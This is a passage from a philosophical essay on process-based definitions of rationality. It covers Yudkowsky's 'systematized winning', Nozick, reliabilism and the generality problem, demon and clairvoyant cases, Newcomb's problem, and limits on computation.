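# Process-based definitions of rationality and the problem of identifying the goal

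## Rationality defined by how an agent thinks and acts

Rationality is a standard for judging what people believe and do. Philosophers, economists and psychologists all use the word but disagree about what it covers. *Foundations of Rationality* (Chater, 2025) describes it as one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined. Most philosophers used to treat "rational" as a term of praise, so that to think rationally is to think as one should. Some philosophers now dispute this, according to an article on Oxford University Press's blog.

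Process-based definitions apply the term "rational" to processes, which are repeatable ways of forming beliefs or choosing actions. A process is rational when it reaches a goal systematically and not by luck. For example, checking the forecast every morning is a process, and the belief that today will stay dry is one of its products. The goal is whatever outcome we use to judge the process's success, such as truth, money, or the safety of one's children.

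### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

Writers on the subject usually distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns forming beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave both a process-based reading in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, a 2009 essay on LessWrong, a website about improving human reasoning. He defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values".

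Each kind of rationality has a mathematical theory behind it. For belief, it is probability theory. Experimental psychologists have found that some people think a man named Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. Every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz, so the first cannot be more likely than the second, and the judgement is mistaken whatever Bill is like.

For choice it is decision theory, which starts from preferences, meaning an agent's rankings of some outcomes above others. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers mark outcomes the agent ranks higher. When the agent does not know which outcome an action will bring, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

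EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose Bob is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He would most like to stay dry with his hands free (utility 10), then to carry an umbrella all day (8), then to get soaked (0). He puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while carrying it gives him 8 in any weather, so he should leave it. If the chance of rain is above 20 per cent, he should take it. The sizes of the gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting soaked has a utility of −20 instead of 0, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so he should carry it even at a 10 per cent chance of rain, though he still ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

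Yudkowsky does not define rationality as obedience to this mathematics, for two reasons. Nobody can carry out the full calculations for most real problems, and theorists dispute the rules themselves in some unusual cases. He favours updating beliefs by the laws of probability because he expects that style of thinking to bring him systematically closer to an accurate picture of the world. So he judges the mathematics by whether it helps him reach that goal.

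### From "winning" to cognitive algorithms

Yudkowsky had made the same point more combatively a year earlier, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008): "Rational agents should WIN". The essay discusses a puzzle in which people who follow a respectable argument predictably end up poorer than people who ignore it. By 2009 he had rephrased the point as "rationality is systematized winning". He uses "winning" to mean getting outcomes that rank higher in one's own preferences. Since most people's preferences include the welfare of others, winning need not come at anyone's expense.

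The slogan was aimed at the habit of treating some ritual of thought as reasonable by definition and then blaming the world when the ritual kept failing. The advice in the LessWrong wiki's summary of the 2008 post is to "change the ritual". In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, Raemon, a long-standing LessWrong writer, describes two audiences for the slogan. Some readers were "straw Vulcans", named after the caricature of the logical Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, who cared about the rituals of logic and did not notice when these got in the way of what they wanted. Others were critics who took such behaviour to refute rationality as a whole. The slogan was a reply to both, because overthinking that predictably keeps you from getting what you want is not rational.

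Yudkowsky's *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms* (October 2012) gives a more careful wording, reserving "rational" for "cognitive algorithms which systematically promote map-territory correspondences or goal achievement". A cognitive algorithm is a procedure the mind follows, and a map-territory correspondence is a match between belief and reality. Yudkowsky's test for whether the word is needed is to delete it and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. "It's rational to believe the sky is blue" loses nothing when shortened to "the sky is blue". But "it's rational to believe more in hypotheses that make successful experimental predictions" is advice about how to form beliefs, and without the word one has to write out what the advice is for. Two days later, in *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational*, Yudkowsky applied the test to dieting. An article comparing the evidence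 for four diets is about optimal dieting. An article on why people finish food they don't want because they have already paid for it comes closer to rational dieting, since its subject is a way of thinking.

The test works a little less well for beliefs that turn out false. If Bob reads three good forecasts of a dry day and then it rains, "it was rational for Bob to expect a dry day" cannot be shortened to "the day was dry" without losing the information that Bob approached the question well. This complicates the sky example, but it fits the 2012 definition well, since "rational" again describes a procedure.

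Raemon prefers the 2012 wording to the slogan, mostly for practical reasons. Some ways to win have little to do with reasoning, such as copying what your neighbours do and working hard at it. If every strategy that works counts as rationality, the term is no longer informative. Winning at life in general is also hard to learn from, because the results arrive slowly and are largely obscured by chance. A teacher who asks only whether the students are winning may wait years for an answer and still not know whether the teaching had anything to do with it. Raemon also worries that people who join a community to win, and don't much mind holding false beliefs along the way, will be worse at telling whether they are winning. He presents this as an empirical claim about how the slogan affects people and groups who focus on it. His evidence is his own observation of one community, so the claim carries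 only the weight of an informed participant's impression.

A commenter who described himself as a trader objected that if copying the neighbours is what works, then copying them is rational, and working out whom to copy is a large part of rationality. Raemon had already agreed that the rational move is the one that wins, given what the agent starts with, and that choosing among tools is a central skill. But he denies that years spent studying the skill must benefit the person who studies it. The two positions are compatible because using a process is different from studying it. Copying the most successful farmer in the village is a repeatable and possibly very reliable way of choosing, and a farmer who does it can be rational without having read anything about rationality.

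The philosopher Max Black had a worry similar to Raemon's about the word "rationality" losing its content. Michael Oakeshott had suggested that rational conduct is conduct faithful to a knowledge of how to behave well, and Black pointed out that a good tennis player, a good drill sergeant and a good swindler all meet that description. He thought that if rationality is only skill, we hardly need the word. Limiting it to ways of forming beliefs and making choices partly answers his objection, because it then covers how the swindler chooses his victims but not his sleight of hand.

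### Reasons and reliability

Robert Nozick had worked out a more demanding version of the idea in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Pacuit (2010) draws two themes from the book in the lecture slides *Rationality*. The first is that whether a belief or an act is rational depends on the reasons for it. The second is that rationality depends on reliability, so a belief is rational if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and an act is rational if it comes from one that reliably achieves specified goals. Nozick thought that neither theme was enough alone, because "reliability without reasons seems blind" and reasons that do not lead to truth or success seem to have no merit.

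Nozick also proposed a way to combine reasons and reliability. According to the *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, a university web page, he held that a rational belief must come from a network of reasons for and against it, and that the use of those reasons must be what makes the belief reliable. A person who has good reasons but is usually right because of something else does not meet this condition. Nozick left unclear how much reliability a rational belief needs.

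Nozick differs from Yudkowsky in requiring reasons. For Nozick, my belief that I am seeing blue may be true but doesn't seem rational, since I did not weigh anything to reach it. Yudkowsky's first example of epistemic rationality is opening one's eyes and forming a picture of the room, and he explicitly extends the standard to hunches, urges and wordless intuitions. But Nozick did not think that weighing reasons had to resemble a philosopher's argument. He suggested that it might be more like the output of many processors working in parallel, with error correction and constant adjustment of how much each one counts. This brings his view closer to Yudkowsky's, though only Yudkowsky's counts ordinary eyesight as rational.

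Nozick held that a rational agent should look for bias in its own process, including bias in how its rules came about, a requirement the LessWrong definitions leave implicit. His example is a firm in which nobody discriminates against members of a certain group and no written policy mentions them, but someone drafted the policies so that no member of the group will ever qualify. Each hiring decision follows the rules, so checking individual decisions would miss the bias in how the rules were written.

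### Three rival standards

The most obvious alternative is to call an action rational if it was an effective way for the agent to get what she wanted, but an example from Pacuit shows that this can give the wrong verdict. Bob checks the local news, a weather site and the newspaper, which all forecast a fine day, so he leaves his umbrella at home and gets drenched in a freak storm. Charles never looks at a forecast, but he takes an umbrella that day because his Ouija board told him to, and he stays dry. Judged by results, Charles was rational and Bob was not.

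A first repair is to ask whether the action would have worked if the agent's beliefs had been true. By this test Bob is rational, but so is Charles, because he believes his Ouija board. Pacuit's final version requires that the agent choose the action because she *soundly* believes it to be her best prospect. This version depends mostly on what "soundly" means, and a process-based definition is one way to specify that. Forecasts get the weather right much more often than Ouija boards do, and the result on one afternoon hardly changes that.

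A second rival definition is structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. We can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the shop, the bike or her reasons for going. The contrast with a process-based definition is sharpest here, because judging whether a process is reliable requires knowing about the world in which it runs.

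A person can meet either standard without meeting the other. A man who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can fly has consistent beliefs, but he could die acting on them. Nozick doubted that strict consistency is the best policy for someone who wants many true beliefs. A person with a thousand well-supported beliefs who also believes, sensibly, that a few of them must be wrong holds an inconsistent set. If she gave up beliefs until the set was consistent, she could lose hundreds of true ones to remove a few errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that epistemologists now widely reject the view that coherence is all there is to rational belief, though some philosophers hold that it is all there is to rationality in general.

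The third rival, substantive rationality, defines rationality as responsiveness to reasons and is the orthodox view among epistemologists. On this view, believing in astrology is irrational because the evidence is against it, and staking one's life savings on a horse is irrational because there are strong reasons not to, even if the gambler's attitudes are coherent. One difficulty is that people can be unaware of reasons. If Lois doesn't know that her fish contains salmonella, she has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is hardly irrational if she does. Defenders reply that only the reasons available to her count.

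Lois is also rational under a process-based definition, because eating fish that looks and smells fresh is a policy that seldom goes wrong. A theorist of reasons can condemn the gambler's bet outright, but someone using a process-based definition must first ask what the gambler wants. If he wants to be solvent next year, betting everything on one horse is a terrible method, but if the thrill matters more to him than anything else, it may serve him well. Calling a method "rational" in this sense therefore doesn't endorse the goal. A murderer's method of choosing weapons may be rational relative to his goal, but it does not follow that he has any good reason to pursue that goal.

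### A schema

Together, these texts suggest that a process is rational relative to a goal, a range of situations and a set of feasible alternatives when it reaches the goal reliably and because of how it works. None of them states this in quite this form.

The goal comes first because, as the gambler shows, we can't judge whether an agent is rational without one, and the schema does not supply it. The schema includes a range of situations because forecasts that serve Bob well at home might be useless on a mountain. It refers to feasible alternatives because, as Yudkowsky admits, nobody can do the full calculations, and it makes little sense to fault Bob for not using a method that no human could carry out. Herbert Simon's notion of procedural rationality starts from a similar concern. The last clause is a looser form of Nozick's causal demand, with "how it works" in place of "the use of reasons"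 so that eyesight can qualify. It excludes an Ouija board that happened to be right every day for a year. The following sections examine each part in turn, starting with what makes success systematic.

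## Success that is systematic and not luck

In Pacuit's example, Bob reads three weather forecasts and gets soaked, while Charles obeys his Ouija board and stays dry. Bob acted rationally and Charles did not, so success on one occasion is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

Success on many occasions can still be due to luck. A worthless method may happen to work for years, and even a good method may succeed on a given day for reasons unrelated to what makes it good. Systematic success therefore has to meet at least three conditions: the success rate is high, the success comes from competence, and the competence belongs to the agent and not to her circumstances.

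### Success rates

Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 300. Bob's forecasts correctly predict rain on 54 of those days and wrongly predict it on 12 dry days. Charles follows his board, which has him carry an umbrella on a random half of all days. Bob will get soaked 6 times and Charles about 30. If we score each day with the utilities from Bob's earlier umbrella decision (10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting soaked), Bob averages 9.36 and Charles 8. Charles would also average 8 if he carried an umbrella every day, so he gains nothing by using the board. But he will have his umbrella on about three of the six days when Bob gets soaked, and anyone who compares the two men on one of those days will wrongly conclude that Charles makes better decisions.

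It is harder to say how high the rate must be. Philosophers have discussed this mostly for beliefs, as part of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory leaves the threshold vague, somewhere well above 50% and possibly below 100%. "Justified" may not mean quite the same as "rational", but process reliabilism is the most similar theory to a process-based definition of rationality that philosophers have worked out in detail, and most of the objections to it also apply to such a definition.

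No fixed threshold for the success rate would work for actions, because we have to compare a method's rate with the rates of other methods the agent could feasibly have used. A surgeon who chooses an operation that saves 30 per cent of patients may be choosing very well if every other treatment saves 10 per cent. A method that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is a poor choice if an equally easy one succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

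Rates also need care when beliefs come in degrees. We can't judge a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain as right or wrong from the next day's weather alone, but over a year we can check whether it rained on 80 per cent of the days for which the forecaster gave that figure. If her numbers match the frequencies, she is well calibrated. Alvin Goldman, the main founder of process reliabilism, pointed out that calibration can be an accident. Someone whose opinions happen to be 70 per cent true could hold every one of them with 70 per cent confidence and be perfectly calibrated, with no good reason for that confidence in most cases. Jeffrey Dunn replies that we should also look at nearby possibilities, meaning ways things could easily have gone. If the 70 per cent was a fluke, the match between confidence and frequency will disappear in many of them. So a defender has to count possible cases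 as well as actual ones to distinguish a good method from a long run of luck.

### Success because of competence

Guaranteed success doesn't make a belief justified. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, imagines that Nelson believes a very complicated mathematical truth. Mathematical truths can't be false, so anyone who believes this one is bound to be right. But Nelson arrived at it through utterly confused reasoning, so his belief isn't justified.

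In another example, Humperdink studies logic with a charlatan named Elmer Fraud, who teaches him that any "either/or" statement with at least 40 alternatives is very probably true. Humperdink then believes one such statement whose seventh alternative happens to be "I exist". Anyone who believes this statement must exist, so the belief cannot be false. Humperdink hasn't noticed this and believes the statement because of Fraud's rule, so his belief is infallible but silly. Goldman concludes that a theory of justified belief must refer to what causes the belief.

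Ernest Sosa gave the best-known account of what the right sort of cause would be. *Knowing full well* treats a belief as a performance that we can judge as we would an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. *Epistemic Explanations*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Sosa's later books, illustrates the difference with a skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and a second blows back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the second gust put it back on target.

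Sosa uses aptness to define knowledge, but rationality seems to require less. On the day of the freak storm, Bob's belief was adroit but inaccurate, and he was still rational. Now suppose that the forecasters wrongly predict rain, a printing error changes "wet" to "dry" in all Bob's sources, and the day turns out dry. Bob formed his belief competently, but it is true only because the two errors cancelled out, like the two gusts of wind. Most epistemologists would say he didn't know that the day would be dry, but he was as rational as on any other morning.

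When we judge a method's rationality by its whole record, most of its successes have to be apt. If Charles's board gave him a lucky answer every day for a year, he would have 365 accurate answers, none of them apt.

Sosa describes a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Knowing when to try can be part of it. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, he contrasts competitive archers, who have little choice about which shots to attempt, with hunters, who must decide whether a shot is worth the risk. The hunter is the better model for rational choice. A hunter who keeps shooting at animals far out of range is making bad decisions, even if his aim is perfect.

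Even an apt success can contain some luck. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. His good eyesight seems to explain why he correctly believes that he sees a barn, yet he would have been wrong about almost any other building there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Duncan Pritchard responds by adding a safety condition, which requires that the person could not easily have held the belief falsely. Since Henry's eyesight is no worse in this district than elsewhere, a defender of the competence requirement must specify the surroundings in which a person has to be competent.

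### What belongs to the agent

Some things that systematically help people reach their goals have nothing to do with how they think. Julia Galef worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. Her 2013 LessWrong post, *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, favoured looking for general methods that "systematically perform well" over defending methods on abstract grounds. A commenter objected that money generally helps people achieve their goals, and asked whether depositing $10,000 in your bank account would make you more instrumentally rational. Another commenter replied that rationality has to be "systematic and agent-internal". The deposit is neither, because it happens once and isn't part of how you think.

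But the second commenter admitted that a steady paycheck is a harder case, because a person who spends it well will get what she wants more often, year after year. We can't rule the money out just because it is outside her head. We can imagine a species that stores its wealth as memorised passcodes, and that wealth would be in their heads without being a way of thinking. Conversely, someone who starts making better financial decisions with a calculator does seem to have improved her reasoning, although part of it now happens in the calculator. The commenter despaired of drawing a clear line.

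Another participant drew the line fairly well by suggesting that money gives you better options but doesn't help you decide among them. We can test for this difference by keeping a person's options fixed, changing the thing in question, and seeing whether she chooses better. The calculator improves her choices under this test, but the paycheck doesn't.

The results for graphic design are mixed. The first commenter had argued that if instrumental rationality means mental skills that help people achieve their goals, learning graphic design must make you more rational, because you could then earn money anywhere with a computer. The second accepted this for people likely to use the skill, but noted that learning it might not be worth it. A trained designer chooses better between two layouts, so by the test above, her training is part of how she makes such choices. But the extra income comes from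 job offers she would not otherwise have had, and in that respect her skill resembles the paycheck. The first commenter preferred to reserve "rationality" for mental skills that many people can use in many situations, which would exclude graphic design as too specialised, whoever has the skill.

The test also explains why Bob gets credit for using forecasts even though meteorologists do most of the work. He chose a good source and, we hope, would abandon it if it became unreliable. If the newspaper began printing forecasts at random, his method would become useless even though he hadn't changed. Sanford Goldberg has similarly argued that whether a belief you got from someone else is justified depends partly on how reliably that person formed theirs.

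Requiring the process to be inside the agent's head isn't enough either. Goldman imagines a surgeon who accidentally puts a patient's brain into a state, B, that automatically makes the patient believe "I am in brain-state B". The belief is in the patient's brain and is bound to be true, but it results from the surgeon's mistake. To handle these cases, a defender has to say that the process must play a part in how the agent forms beliefs or selects among options, wherever its components are.

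### One episode, many processes

A success rate belongs to a repeatable type of process, but what Bob did on the morning of the storm happened only once. To give it a rate, we have to choose one of the many types it was an example of. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned it into perhaps the most widely discussed objection to the theory.

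In their example, a woman called Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She has formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and has identified a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable still. She has also classified a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass, and attempts to do that generally fail.

The same thing happens with Bob. Suppose he has kept a record of every forecast he has believed:

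| Description of what Bob did | Days | Forecast correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a forecast | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Believed a forecast on which three sources agreed | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Did so during the storm season | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Did so with a freak storm on its way | 4 | 0 | 0% |

All four descriptions are true of the morning Bob got soaked. If a rational method has to be right at least 80 per cent of the time, he was rational according to the top two rows and irrational according to the bottom two. Narrowing the description doesn't help, because eventually it fits only that one morning, and the success rate is then either 0 or 100 per cent. Very broad descriptions lump together beliefs of different quality. For example, a brief glance can tell you there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

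Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and explain those verdicts by reliability. The first requirement rules out choosing a description case by case to get the answer one already favours. They compare this to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, and then deciding which horses were suitable after seeing the results. The last requirement rules out a theory with only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", because the adequacy of the evidence, rather than reliability, would explain the verdicts. They thought the prospects for meeting all three requirements were "worse than bleak".

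Some reliabilists have looked to ordinary ways of classifying things. Erik Olsson draws on Eleanor Rosch's research on naming, which found that people overwhelmingly call a labrador a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Martin Jönsson then showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The participants tended to choose the same verbs, and their estimates of how reliable each process was correlated with their judgements of whether the belief was justified. This is decent evidence that our ordinary descriptions of thinking are less arbitrary than the objection suggests. It doesn't show that they are specific enough, since "glancing" is an ordinary description that covers both the tree and its leaves.

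Others look to psychology to identify the process that actually produced a belief. William Alston suggested that each belief results from a single psychologically real function from inputs to beliefs. Conee and Feldman replied that many such functions, broad and narrow, operate at once. Choosing the narrowest gives strange results. Suppose Jones believes nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, the narrow process leading from that look to the belief "elm" never fails, so Jones counts as being as well justified as an expert.

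James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing among psychological processes: take the broadest class of episodes that use the same information-processing procedure, and divide it until no further division would change the success rate. Julien Dutant and Olsson objected that this either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability collapse into truth. The table shows how the collapse could happen. The storm season affects the success rate, so we divide there. An approaching freak storm also affects it, so we divide again, and Bob's rate falls to zero simply because he was wrong. Jack Lyons's more recent version admits only factors that affect the person's own processing in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. An undetected approaching storm does not affect Bob's thinking, so on this version it would not count against him.

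Mark Heller argued that context determines which type we mean. This works in some conversations. If Jones says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key, we know what he means when he later calls the way he just started it "reliable". But Conee and Feldman point out that most remarks about what people know come with no such list. A speaker can also have the wrong process in mind. Someone may dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because she saw it only for a moment in bad light, when she had actually recognised it by its song.

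A different kind of reply is that everyone has this problem. Juan Comesaña argues that any theory of justified belief must say what it is for a belief to be based on certain evidence, and will meet the same difficulty there. Michael Bishop also holds that the problem is general, though *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee 2013) disputes his examples. Goldman's own later reply describes a man who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique. The man can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable, though he couldn't describe it in any detail. I think Goldman is right about Geraldine, but the example is easy because no plausible description of her technique would make it unreliable, whereas in Bob's case the answer depends on which description we choose.

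A process-based definition of rationality is partly meant to help people adopt better methods, so we can restrict the descriptions to policies that the agent could follow with the information she has. A theory of justified belief may not have this reason for the restriction. Bob could follow "trust three forecasts that agree", or "trust them except in the storm season", because he knows the date. He couldn't follow "trust them except when a freak storm is coming", so we can exclude the bottom row of the table. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) makes a similar proposal, that the relevant type depends on how the agent forms her degree of confidence.

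This narrows the choice, but not always to one policy. While identifying a tree, Smith may concentrate, recall which trees grow locally and count the points on a leaf, and she could keep or drop each habit separately. A defender therefore has to name the policy being judged. If Bob knew that forecasts were poor in the storm season, we can criticise his policy of trusting them all year round and still approve of his checking three sources.

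### Demon worlds and normal conditions

Once we have named the policy, we still have to decide where and when to measure its success. Alston answered that a reliable process would produce mostly true beliefs over a wide range of the situations we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman ask who "we" are, and whether fatigue, drunkenness or space travel counts as typical. Matthew Frise raises a similar question about time. Weather forecasting has improved, so believing the forecast is a more reliable method now than it was twenty years ago, and we need to know which years to count.

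The hardest version of the problem is a thought experiment that Stewart Cohen and others put forward in the 1980s, in which a demon gives everyone in a world perceptual experiences exactly like ours, all of them false. Perception is unreliable there, so process reliabilism seems to imply that the inhabitants' beliefs about their surroundings are unjustified. Yet they reason as carefully as we do from the same experiences, so it seems harsh to call them irrational for believing what they see.

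The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One measures reliability in our world instead of the victims' world. Comesaña holds that "justified" can be read relative to either world, and that the victims' beliefs are justified relative to ours but not to theirs. Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham measure reliability under the normal conditions for using a process. Normal conditions for perception include no demons, so the victims' perception counts as reliable, though nobody has given a fully satisfactory account of "normal". A third group accepts that the victims are unjustified but tries to soften the verdict by noting, for example, that they may be blameless and that their reasoning would still lead from true premises to true conclusions.

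The answer that requires the least change to a process-based definition is to specify the range of situations in which a method is assessed. We can say without contradiction that the victims' way of forming beliefs works well in ordinary conditions and badly in the demon's world. When we call them rational, we have the ordinary conditions in mind. The advice to change a method that keeps failing doesn't help them, because the demon also hides the failures. If they could see that they kept failing, they would have different evidence, and carrying on might be irrational.

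A defender who takes this line has to give up the simpler view that a method is rational if it works in whatever environment the agent happens to be in. Some rational people will do badly all their lives through no fault in their thinking.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's example (1980) presents the opposite difficulty. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, without any vision of the city or feeling of seeing anything. The belief is true, and a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it. Norman's case fits Nozick's remark that reliability without reasons seems blind.

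Requiring reasons would exclude Norman, but it might exclude ordinary eyesight too, as Nozick's own requirement did. Comesaña tries to avoid this by requiring evidence and counting experiences as evidence. Someone who sees a tree has a visual experience to base her belief on, while Norman has no evidence for his. Lyons instead holds that a belief we don't infer from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight meets this condition, but clairvoyance that began after an encounter with radioactive waste does not. However, the condition seems to make too much depend on Norman's past. If he had grown up with the power and still didn't know he had it, many people would find his belief about the President just as odd.

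Goldman once suggested that our reaction comes from how we judge others. We keep mental lists of good and bad methods, based on their records in the actual world, and clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. That may well be why Norman strikes us as irrational, but it doesn't show whether he is.

A more useful diagnosis draws on the generality problem. Norman's belief came from a process that never fails, but he also followed a policy of accepting convictions that appear from nowhere without asking about their source. People who follow that policy are often wrong. Norman can tell that a belief has appeared from nowhere but not that it comes from genuine clairvoyance, so he is in a position to follow or reject only the broader policy. On this view, a defender can call Norman irrational without requiring reasons for every belief, but she has to add that an agent's process includes how she decides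 which of her own faculties to trust.

If Norman wrote down his hunches and checked them against the newspapers, his trust in them would be rational after a hundred successes. The check has to be independent of the hunches, and Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows why. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge reads, with no prior evidence that it works. Each time she looks, she concludes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right that time. After enough such "successes", she concludes that it is reliable. Her investigation could never have counted against the gauge, so it doesn't support her conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem affects any theory that lets people rely on a source before they have evidence for it. One proposed remedy is to disqualify investigations that could only have come out one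 way.

### Newcomb's problem

In the cases so far, the agent's surroundings helped or hindered her regardless of how she reasoned. In Newcomb's problem, the puzzle behind Yudkowsky's slogan about winning, her surroundings depend on how she reasons. A being called Omega shows you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take either B alone or both boxes. Omega has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would take only B, and left B empty otherwise. Its predictions have been right 99 times out of 100.

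| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. Taking both therefore leaves you $1,000 better off whether B is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

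The argument for taking only B uses the expected-utility formula from the previous section, with dollars as utilities. Given that you take only B, there is a 99 per cent chance that Omega predicted it, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, there is a 1 per cent chance that B is full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking only B has the higher expected payoff whenever Omega's predictions are right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

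The two arguments use different probabilities. The second treats your choice as evidence about what is in box B, as evidential decision theory does. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice would cause. If q is the probability that B is full, and your choice has no effect on q, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky thinks the results settle the matter. People who take only B nearly always leave with a million dollars, and he sees no point in insisting that people who take both boxes reasoned better. Defenders of taking both reply that those people never had a million available to them. Omega had left box B empty before they chose, and they took all the money there was.

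A process-based definition judges methods by their results, but whether it supports Yudkowsky's case for taking only box B depends on what counts as the same situation. If a situation includes the contents of box B, taking both boxes does better by $1,000 in every situation. If a situation begins before Omega makes its prediction, the agent's method helps determine what goes into the box, and taking only B does far better. Both sides can agree that someone who could choose her method before Omega examined her should choose the method of taking only B. They disagree about whether acting on that method is still rational once the boxes are in front of her.

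Defining rationality by what "systematically achieves the goal" doesn't solve Newcomb's problem until a defender adds a rule about which facts to hold fixed when comparing methods. Yudkowsky's side varies everything that depends on the agent's method, including other people's predictions of it. The opposing side holds fixed whatever the present choice can't affect. The definition has a clear meaning under either rule, and the word "systematically" gives no reason to prefer one.

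### A predictor that rewards irrationality

Newcomb's Omega pays people according to what they choose, regardless of how they reached the choice. So Yudkowsky says rationalists should never envy anyone else's mere decisions, because they could make the same decisions themselves. A commenter on LessWrong proposed a different Omega, which puts the million in box B if and only if you are irrational.

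Suppose we define a rational method as one that earns at least as much as any other feasible method in the situation the agent faces, and the only two methods are taking both boxes and taking only B. Then there is no consistent way to label the methods rational or irrational. If taking both is irrational, Omega fills box B and the method earns $1,001,000. Nothing could earn more, so the method would have to be rational. If taking both is rational, Omega leaves box B empty and the method earns $1,000. In that case, if taking only B is irrational, it earns $1,000,000, so taking both is no longer the best method and can't be rational. If taking only B is rational, it earns nothing, which is less than $1,000, so it can't be rational either.

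The contradiction arises because the definition makes rationality depend on payoffs that Omega sets according to who is rational. A defender can avoid it by fixing the range of situations in advance and leaving this one out. "Irrational" then means something like "uses methods that do badly in ordinary life". This Omega gives the million to people who meet that description, so careful reasoners predictably get less, just as people born on other days would lose out if a millionaire gave money only to people born on a Tuesday.

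The drawback is that "rational agents should win" must then have exceptions. An agent who hears about this Omega in advance might take a drug that ruins her reasoning for an hour. Taking the drug could be an excellent decision by ordinary standards, even though everything she thought during that hour would be irrational.

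## Definitions for agents with limited time and computing power

A process-based definition compares an agent's method with the alternatives available to her, so its defenders have to say which methods count as available. Bob could have read a fourth forecast before he left his umbrella at home, but he could not have simulated the atmosphere in his head, even though that would keep him dry more often.

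### Standards nobody can meet

Some familiar standards of rationality are impossible for any human to meet. One is that a rational person has no inconsistent beliefs. Someone whose beliefs involve 140 logically independent statements would have to go through 2^140 combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10^42, to check them by brute force. A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to do this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, which takes the example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Planning is similarly hard. The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that a week with 300 decisions and two options for each allows 2^300 possible plans, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

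A standard that everyone fails by an enormous margin is of little use for judging who reasons well. It can also be bad advice, because imitating an unlimited reasoner is often a poor way to use limited time. A chess player with unlimited computing power would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but a human player who tried this would run out of time while still working on her first candidate move. Cherniak made a similar point about consistency, arguing that people often have better things to do than search their beliefs for contradictions.

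Some defenders of ideal standards compare them to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics. Jennifer Carr gives a more careful defence in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*. She argues that ideal and ordinary judgements rank possible states of belief in the same order and differ only in which limits they hold fixed. In her example, Kerry has library books due at 6 p.m., but at 5:40 she is an hour away. Kerry ought to return the books by six, but given the time and her location, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because only the second takes her location as fixed.

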